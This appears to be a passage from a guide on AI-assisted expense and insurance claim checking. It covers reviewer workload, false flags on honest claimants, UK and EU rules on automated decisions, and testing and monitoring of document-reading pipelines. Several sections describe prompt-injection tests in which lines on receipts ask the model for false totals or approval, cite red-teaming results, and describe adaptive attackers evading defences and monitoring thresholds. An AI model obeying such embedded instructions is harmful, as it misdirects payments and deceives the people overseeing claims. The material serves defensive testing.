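Six minutes may be enough to compare a lunch receipt with a card payment, but not to read a surgeon's report or call a garage. An insurer should set the review time by type of claim. If the queue grows beyond what reviewers can handle, the insurer needs more reviewers or a different threshold, because reviewers who get only 30 seconds per claim will approve or reject it without checking it. Low-ranked claims also need a deadline, or they may wait indefinitely behind each new batch of larger ones.

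### Honest people in the queue

In the detector example, 2,289 of the flagged receipts are genuine. If the company asked each of those claimants for more evidence and each spent 15 minutes finding it, honest employees would lose about 570 hours, twice the time the reviewers spend. If the company searched the card records first, it would have to contact only 458 honest employees.

Several ordinary habits can make a genuine claim look false.

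| What the claimant did | Why the software may object | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed a crumpled receipt in poor light | Two readings of the total differ | A new photograph |
| Asked the restaurant to reprint a lost receipt | It has a later print date or resembles an earlier claim | The restaurant's record of the sale |
| Recreated a lost receipt with AI | The picture is generated | The card payment and a signed statement |
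| Used a phone or scanning app that sharpens pictures | Smoothing resembles an image generator's work | The original file, another photograph or an inspection |
| Asked a chatbot to tidy an account of an accident | The wording resembles AI text | Questions about the accident |

Some people in Emburse's survey admitted to recreating receipts, which means making a false document for a real purchase. A company can reduce the temptation by offering a simple form for lost receipts, and it should tell employees plainly that making their own replacement is against the rules.

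Insurers have a similar problem with photographs and video. In *Woodgate & Clark's Durkin worries as genuine claim footage is being chalked off as AI*, O'Hanlon (2026) reports that the director of investigation at a British loss adjuster is worried about real footage being dismissed as AI-generated. People don't reliably correct this error, since lay people in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) judged 51.3% of real receipts to be synthetic.

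Polished wording is even weaker evidence. Hughes (2026), in *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters*, notes that consumers increasingly use generative AI to navigate claims. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two text detectors on academic abstracts that AI had only lightly edited. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 80% of the edited versions and GPTZero 49%. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of fully AI-written versions that had been run through a tool designed to disguise AI writing. Abstracts differ from accident reports, but an insurer that used such a detector would risk flagging a policyholder who wanted help with grammar and missing a fraudster who disguised the text. It can instead check whether the events in the account happened.

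### Notice, reasons and appeal

A claimant whose payment is on hold should hear about it promptly. The message should name the disputed fact, list several kinds of evidence that could settle it, and give a deadline. For the cash lunch, it might read: "We could not confirm the payment of 45.36. Please send a booking, the restaurant's confirmation or the name of a colleague who was there." The message shouldn't mention fraud if the only evidence is a software flag.

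Claimants can usually respond once they know which fact is in dispute, without seeing the detector's score. If one item on a claim is in doubt, the company can pay for the others while it investigates.

A refusal needs a fuller explanation that states which part of the claim the company refused, which rule and evidence it relied on, and how to appeal. The appeal should go to someone who wasn't involved in the first decision. That person should read the file and the claimant's new evidence before the first reviewer's conclusion, for the same reason that reviewers should see the software's recommendation last.

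If the claimant is right, the company should pay the claim and correct its records. If it leaves a wrong flag in place, such as one caused by a bad scan, the software may count that flag as a past warning when it assesses the same person's later claims.

### The law on automated decisions

In Britain, special rules apply to a decision that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which is how the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a solely automated decision. According to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, these rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and replaced a general ban with a more permissive system of safeguards. Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* lists the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision.

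In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, published draft guidance titled *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* It lists the denial of insurance among the effects of automated decisions that may be significant. For human involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and have the authority to change the outcome before it applies. Occasional spot checks don't count, so if an insurer's software refuses 1,000 claims and a person checks 50, the other 950 are still automated decisions.

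A reviewer who sees only a model's summary would struggle to meet this standard. A draft impact assessment (ICO, 2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

The simplest way to reduce the legal risk is to let software approve a claim or refer it to a reviewer, but never refuse it. A low offer is partly a refusal, so an automatic payment of 600 on a repair claim for 2,400 needs the same care. The draft sets tighter limits on claims that involve health information. It allows solely automated decisions based on such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law provides grounds and a further public-interest condition is met.

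Refusing one lunch receipt may not be significant in this sense, but disciplining an employee over it could be. In one of the draft's examples, a clocking-in system flags repeated lateness and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning. The draft counts the manager's review as meaningful involvement.

Britain's former rule came from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Fieldfisher's *Article 22 Automated individual decision making, including profiling* reproduces the text, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. An insurer settling a claim might rely on one of the exceptions, which covers decisions necessary to perform a contract. Even then, the company must offer human intervention and a way to contest the decision.

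States regulate most insurance in the United States, so an insurer has to check the claims-handling rules of each state where it does business, including rules on deadlines and on the reasons it must give for refusing a claim.

### Whether the EU AI Act's high-risk list covers claims

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on AI systems with high-risk uses, which are listed in Annex III. The insurance entry covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, also states this in *The AI Act and its application in the insurance sector*.

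Claims handling appears to fall outside the entry. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) say that the entry doesn't cover motor or home insurance. Even in health insurance, they exclude systems that check whether a claim is valid or work out how much to pay, and they say fraud detection generally isn't high-risk. But a health insurer's claims system would fall within the entry if it were also used to set a customer's premium. Software that decides on essential public benefits for a public authority comes under a separate entry.

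Employers have to check another part of the list, which covers systems that monitor or evaluate workers' behaviour. The draft gives employee risk profiling as an example of evaluating behaviour, but excludes systems used only to protect company property and assets. A tool that only checks receipts before payment therefore seems to be outside the list. If the company turned the tool's flags into an honesty score for each employee and used it in appraisals, the exclusion would no longer apply.

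Companies have some time to settle such questions. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and the Annex III rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The draft guidelines could still change. Even a system outside the high-risk list remains subject to the GDPR.

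## Testing the pipeline before and after release

A claimant's file passes through every safeguard in turn, and a fault in one can disable the next. The company should therefore test a copy of the whole pipeline, from upload to payment, with prepared documents before the system handles real money. It needs to repeat parts of the test whenever something changes.

### Building matched documents

The best test data to start with is the company's own recent claims, with figures that staff have confirmed against card payments or merchants' records. Public datasets can fill gaps, but they are also incomplete. For example, the receipts that Wang and colleagues collected are 97.9% English, and the tests on them did not systematically add rotation, blur or noise.

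Testers then make several versions of each document, changing one thing at a time.

| Version | What changes | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Nothing | The usual decision and exact figures |
| Neutral text | An added line that gives no instruction | Same as the genuine version |
| Embedded instruction | An added line that asks for a harmless, recognisable output | Same figures and decision, or a referral |
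| Altered value | The total, with and without the other sums recalculated | The claim waits for a person |
| Misleading label, on photographs | A false description beside the damage | Same damage rating, or a referral |
| Poor scan | Creases, blur, bad light or a tilted page | Exact figures, or a request for a new picture |

Testing a neutral version of the added line shows whether the instruction caused a change or whether any extra line would have. When Liu and colleagues replaced append and format instructions with neutral descriptions that kept the same marker, Qwen3-VL-8B never carried out the operation.

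A receipt for a lunch that complies with the expense policy can't show whether a line asking for approval misleads the system, because the system will approve the lunch with or without that line. To test that kind of instruction, the company needs base documents for claims that the system should hold, such as the Saturday lunch.

Tests should also vary the output that the instructions request. Liu and colleagues found that when format instructions asked Qwen to copy a random code, it produced the exact result 94% of the time from text but 78% of the time from page images. With ordinary phrases, text and images did not differ significantly. A test that used only random codes would have made page images look safer than they were.

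To check how the pipeline handles poor scans, testers can print some documents, crumple them and photograph them with ordinary phones, because software blur doesn't reproduce creases or shadows.

All versions of one receipt belong in the same set, either the one developers use to adjust prompts and thresholds or the final test set. Thienpreecha and Subramanian divided their PDFs this way. The final test set should also stay private. NIST, the US standards agency, withholds its test data from model developers so that the data can't end up in training and inflate the scores, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

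### Running the acceptance test

1. Write down in advance which results would stop the release, such as any payment to an unknown account.
2. Copy the live system, with the same file conversion, model version, prompt, picture size and payment limits. Replace the payment service with one that records payments but sends no money.
3. Upload each document as a claimant would, and repeat it several times, because the model's answers can vary.
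4. Save the original file, the exact picture or transcript the model received, its raw reply, the result of each check and the final action.
5. Run the same attacks on a deliberately weakened copy, with the screens off and a model that is easy to mislead.

Running the attacks on the weakened copy shows whether they can work at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls for such a positive control because a failed attack is informative only if it would have worked on a vulnerable system. If the attacks also fail on the weakened copy, they were probably too weak to test the pipeline.

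An attack can change the model's answer without changing the final action, or the reverse. If the model recommends approving the Saturday lunch and the policy code holds it, no money is paid, but the policy code was the only safeguard left. A general-purpose agent may give a normal-looking answer even though it has also emailed a file to an outsider. The test report should therefore give both how often attacks changed the model's answer and how often they changed the action.

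A test also needs to record what happens to a claim after an error. Liu and colleagues did not score replies that hit the length limit, which is reasonable when comparing models. In a claims test, someone has to check whether the pipeline sent the claim behind a cut-off reply to a person or paid it.

### What to measure

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate, for each kind of instruction | Successful attacks ÷ attacks of that kind |
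| Wrong payments by value | Money overpaid, money underpaid and the largest single error, each separately |
| Field accuracy | Exactly right values ÷ documents, for each field |
| Complete accuracy | Documents with every payment field right ÷ documents |
| Errors among automatic payments | Wrong automatic payments ÷ all automatic payments |
| False alarm rate | Genuine documents flagged ÷ genuine documents |
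| Referral rate | Claims sent to a person ÷ all claims, with the reason |

No single row is enough, because a system that refers every claim makes no wrong automatic payments but saves no work. Overpayments and underpayments need separate totals because $100 too much for one employee and $100 too little for another would otherwise cancel out.

Complete accuracy should have its own row because it can be much lower than the scores for individual fields, as it was on Patel and colleagues' synthetic checks.

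Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring rule. On insurance application forms, Patel and colleagues measured GPT-4.1's accuracy at 73.8%, or 76.8% if "true" counted as "yes". *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026), which tests models on degraded pictures, converts answers to a common format, checks for an exact match, and uses GPT-4o to judge some of the rest. For amounts and account numbers, ordinary code can do the whole comparison, as long as it requires every digit to match, even if it ignores currency signs.

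### How an average hides a dangerous result

The 76.8% on insurance forms combines very different results for text and checkboxes. GPT-4.1 got about 93% of the 22 text fields right but only 48% of the nine checkbox fields. A motor insurer that looked only at the average could let a payment depend on a checkbox that the model misreads about half the time.

Attack results need the same breakdown. Suppose a test of 1,500 embedded instructions gives these figures:

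| The instruction asks for | Tests | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remark in the file | 300 | 3 | 1% |
| A different reply layout | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| A wrong date | 300 | 0 | 0% |
| A wrong merchant name | 300 | 6 | 2% |
| A false total | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| All kinds | 1,500 | 69 | 4.6% |

The 4.6% average doesn't represent any of the five results. A dishonest employee who wants money will ask for the false total, which works one time in five. The company could also lower the average without fixing anything by adding more tests of the reply layout.

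NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports tests of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks with five different goals succeeded 57% of the time on average, but both the success rate and the potential harm varied widely by goal, from sending an innocuous email to stealing and deleting files. File theft may deserve more attention than the email even if it succeeds less often.

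Average accuracy on honest documents is useful if it reflects the mix that people actually upload. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) suggests weighting each class of test by how often it occurs in use. If the software reads 98% of clear receipts and 84% of poor ones correctly, a test set with equal numbers of each gives 91%. If a tenth of real uploads are poor, the expected accuracy is 96.6% (0.9 × 98 + 0.1 × 84). This weighting doesn't suit attacks, because the attacker chooses which kind to send.

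### What 300 failed attacks show

Suppose 300 independent attacks all fail. The true success rate, p, may still be above zero, since a rare success can easily be missing from 300 tests. The chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The shortcut 3 ÷ n, which also gave the earlier bounds for the audits and screens, gives the same answer. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for medical trials in which no patient had a side effect, and advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. The bound rises to about 1.6% if one of the 300 attacks succeeds, and to about 2.1% if two do.

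Retries raise the risk, as in the earlier example of a receipt altered 20 times. At 2% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

The next table combines the two calculations. Its last column assumes that the true rate is as high as the upper bound.

| Independent tests without a success | Upper bound for one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
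|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Even if an agent passes all 300 tests, nearly one in ten persistent attackers could still get through. That risk may be tolerable for an agent limited to $75 a claim, but not for one that can change bank details.

### Counting independent tests

Three hundred tests made from 30 receipts, with ten variants each, contain less information than tests on 300 separate receipts. Kaur gives a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by

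1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of variants per receipt and ρ measures how strongly their results agree. With ten variants and a ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 tests are worth about 158 and the upper bound is roughly 1.9%. (Kaur treats this as an approximation.) If all ten variants always gave the same result, each receipt would count as one test, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains, and the bound would be 9.5%.

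Attack wordings can repeat in the same way. A test that pastes ten sentences onto 300 receipts still covers only ten wordings. In an extreme case, *KinyaMed* (2026) describes an evaluation set whose 17,942 rows came from nine sentences.

Repeated runs show how consistently the system handles one document. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates this variation from the differences between test items. Models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, but their answers to any single question were more consistent in one set than in the other. One attack might work on one in fifty uploads of any receipt, while another works every time on one receipt in fifty. Both succeed 2% of the time on average, but resubmitting the same file helps only the first attacker.

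Vendors should state what they counted when they report figures. Kaur cites a model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 that reported harmful answers for 4 of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five answers to each prompt, so readers can't work out the share of harmful answers. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) also warns that a reported 0% without a count may not be an exact zero, since one success in 300 rounds to 0%.

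### Attackers who learn between attempts

The 18.3% figure is correct only if attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts are linked, which sometimes makes repeating an attack less effective. When NIST repeated each of its five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some attacks probably kept failing when repeated.

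A person who changes the receipt after each rejection can succeed more often than the formula predicts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks bypassed 12 defences, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

Part of the test budget should pay for people who try to attack this particular system. NIST and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and then tried them on others. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and chat simulations, so an attacker may not need to know a company's exact setup.

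Old attacks that once fooled a weak model are a poor test for a strong one. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a public competition in which participants found at least one successful attack on each of 13 models. Attacks that beat the more resistant models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round.

If a specialist makes 100 attempts and learns from each, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A failed campaign can still be good evidence, but it doesn't justify the 3% bound that 100 independent tests would. To get a second trial, the company needs another specialist who starts from scratch.

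### Retesting after a change

| Change | What it can affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model or model version | Reading, obedience and reply format | The whole set |
| OCR program | Transcripts and comparisons between readings | Fields, poor scans, hidden text, and embedded instructions if any model receives the transcript |
| Picture size or compression | Small print, written instructions and forgery scores | Poor scans, labels, embedded instructions and detector thresholds |
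| Prompt | What the model treats as permitted, and how it fills fields | Every kind of embedded instruction, and all fields |
| Rules, limits or tools | The final action | Altered values, wrong payments and repeated claims |

A change that helps an agent read documents can also make it easier to attack, as the larger type and wider pages did for Qwen, so accuracy and attack tests have to be run at the same time.

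*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for a retest: pass, fail and inconclusive. The third is necessary because it is often unclear from a small test whether a decline is real or due to chance. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a fall of 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario. Rare errors require far more. Kaur calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% rate and a 0.5% rate requires nearly 3,700 tests of each version.

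The company can avoid some of this work. Tests that stop as soon as the evidence is clear needed 78% fewer runs in Bhardwaj's experiments. If only the payment rules have changed, testers can apply the new rules to the model's stored replies without calling the model again. They can also send the same documents through the old and new versions and examine those whose outcomes differ.

Vendors sometimes update a model without notice. The company should pin the model version if the vendor allows it and, whether or not it can, run a small private set of test documents through the pipeline every day. Fifty documents are enough to reveal a sharp drop in date-reading accuracy, but not a slight rise in the success rate of attacks.

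### What to watch in live claims

Acceptance tests can't include every receipt layout or trick that will arrive later. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which draws on three expert workshops and a review of 87 papers, reports a need for baselines and for thresholds that trigger a review. For claims, four signals are easy to count.

| Signal | What to count | Possible honest cause |
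|---|---|---|
| Near-identical uploads | Versions of one document from the same person or account, including rejected ones | A claimant retook a blurred photograph |
| Claims just below a limit | Claims from $70 to $75, compared with neighbouring ranges | A hotel charges $72 for dinner |
| Disagreement between readers | Different totals from the model and OCR, by merchant and software version | A shop changed its receipt layout |
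| Output outside the expected fields | Replies that code rejects, such as a sentence in a date field | The vendor changed the model |

A small attack can be lost in company-wide counts. Suppose the two readers disagree on 5% of 10,000 receipts a month, or about 500. Chance will often move that number up or down by 40, so 30 manipulated receipts could go unnoticed. If all 30 carry the name of a merchant that normally produces two disagreements a month, they will stand out in a count by merchant.

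The company can lower the limit for human review, for example from $75 to $60, without announcing it. If the cluster of claims just below $75 later moves to just below $60, people have probably worked out where review begins.

None of these signals measures wrong payments directly. Rao and colleagues note that the correct answers needed to check a live system often arrive late, cost a lot or never appear. For example, a card refund may show up weeks after the reimbursement. The random audit of paid claims therefore has to continue, and its results should count towards the month of the payment, not the month of the audit.

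The experts also described logs scattered across separate systems. An investigator can trace a claim across them if it keeps the same reference number from upload to payment.

### After a suspected success

Suppose an audit finds that the software paid the Saturday lunch, and the receipt has a line addressed to the software.

1. **Stop automatic payment.** Switch it off for every claim that uses the same route, and hold approved payments that haven't left yet. Send new claims to reviewers so that honest employees still get their money.
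2. **Keep the evidence.** Save the original file, the exact picture or transcript the model received, the prompt, the model version, the raw reply, the checks and the payment record. Suspend any automatic deletion of these.
3. **Reproduce the failure.** Run the receipt through an isolated copy, with and without the suspicious line. A few failed tries don't clear it, because an attack that works 2% of the time needs 149 independent runs for a 95% chance of appearing once.
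4. **Find similar claims.** Search for the same wording, picture, merchant, employee and bank account, including rejected uploads, which may show when the attempts began. Then search for the same effect, such as weekend meals paid without a trip, since another person may have used different words.
5. **Correct the payments.** Cancel or recover money paid wrongly, and pay any honest claims that the fault blocked. A person should decide whether anyone committed fraud, after hearing the claimant.
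6. **Add the case to the tests.** Include the original receipt, a neutral version and several new wordings. A filter that catches only the original sentence would pass a test that contains nothing else.

Step 1 is much quicker if the company has already built the switch and named the people who may use it. When the repaired system passes the tests, automatic payment can restart with a lower limit and a larger audit sample.
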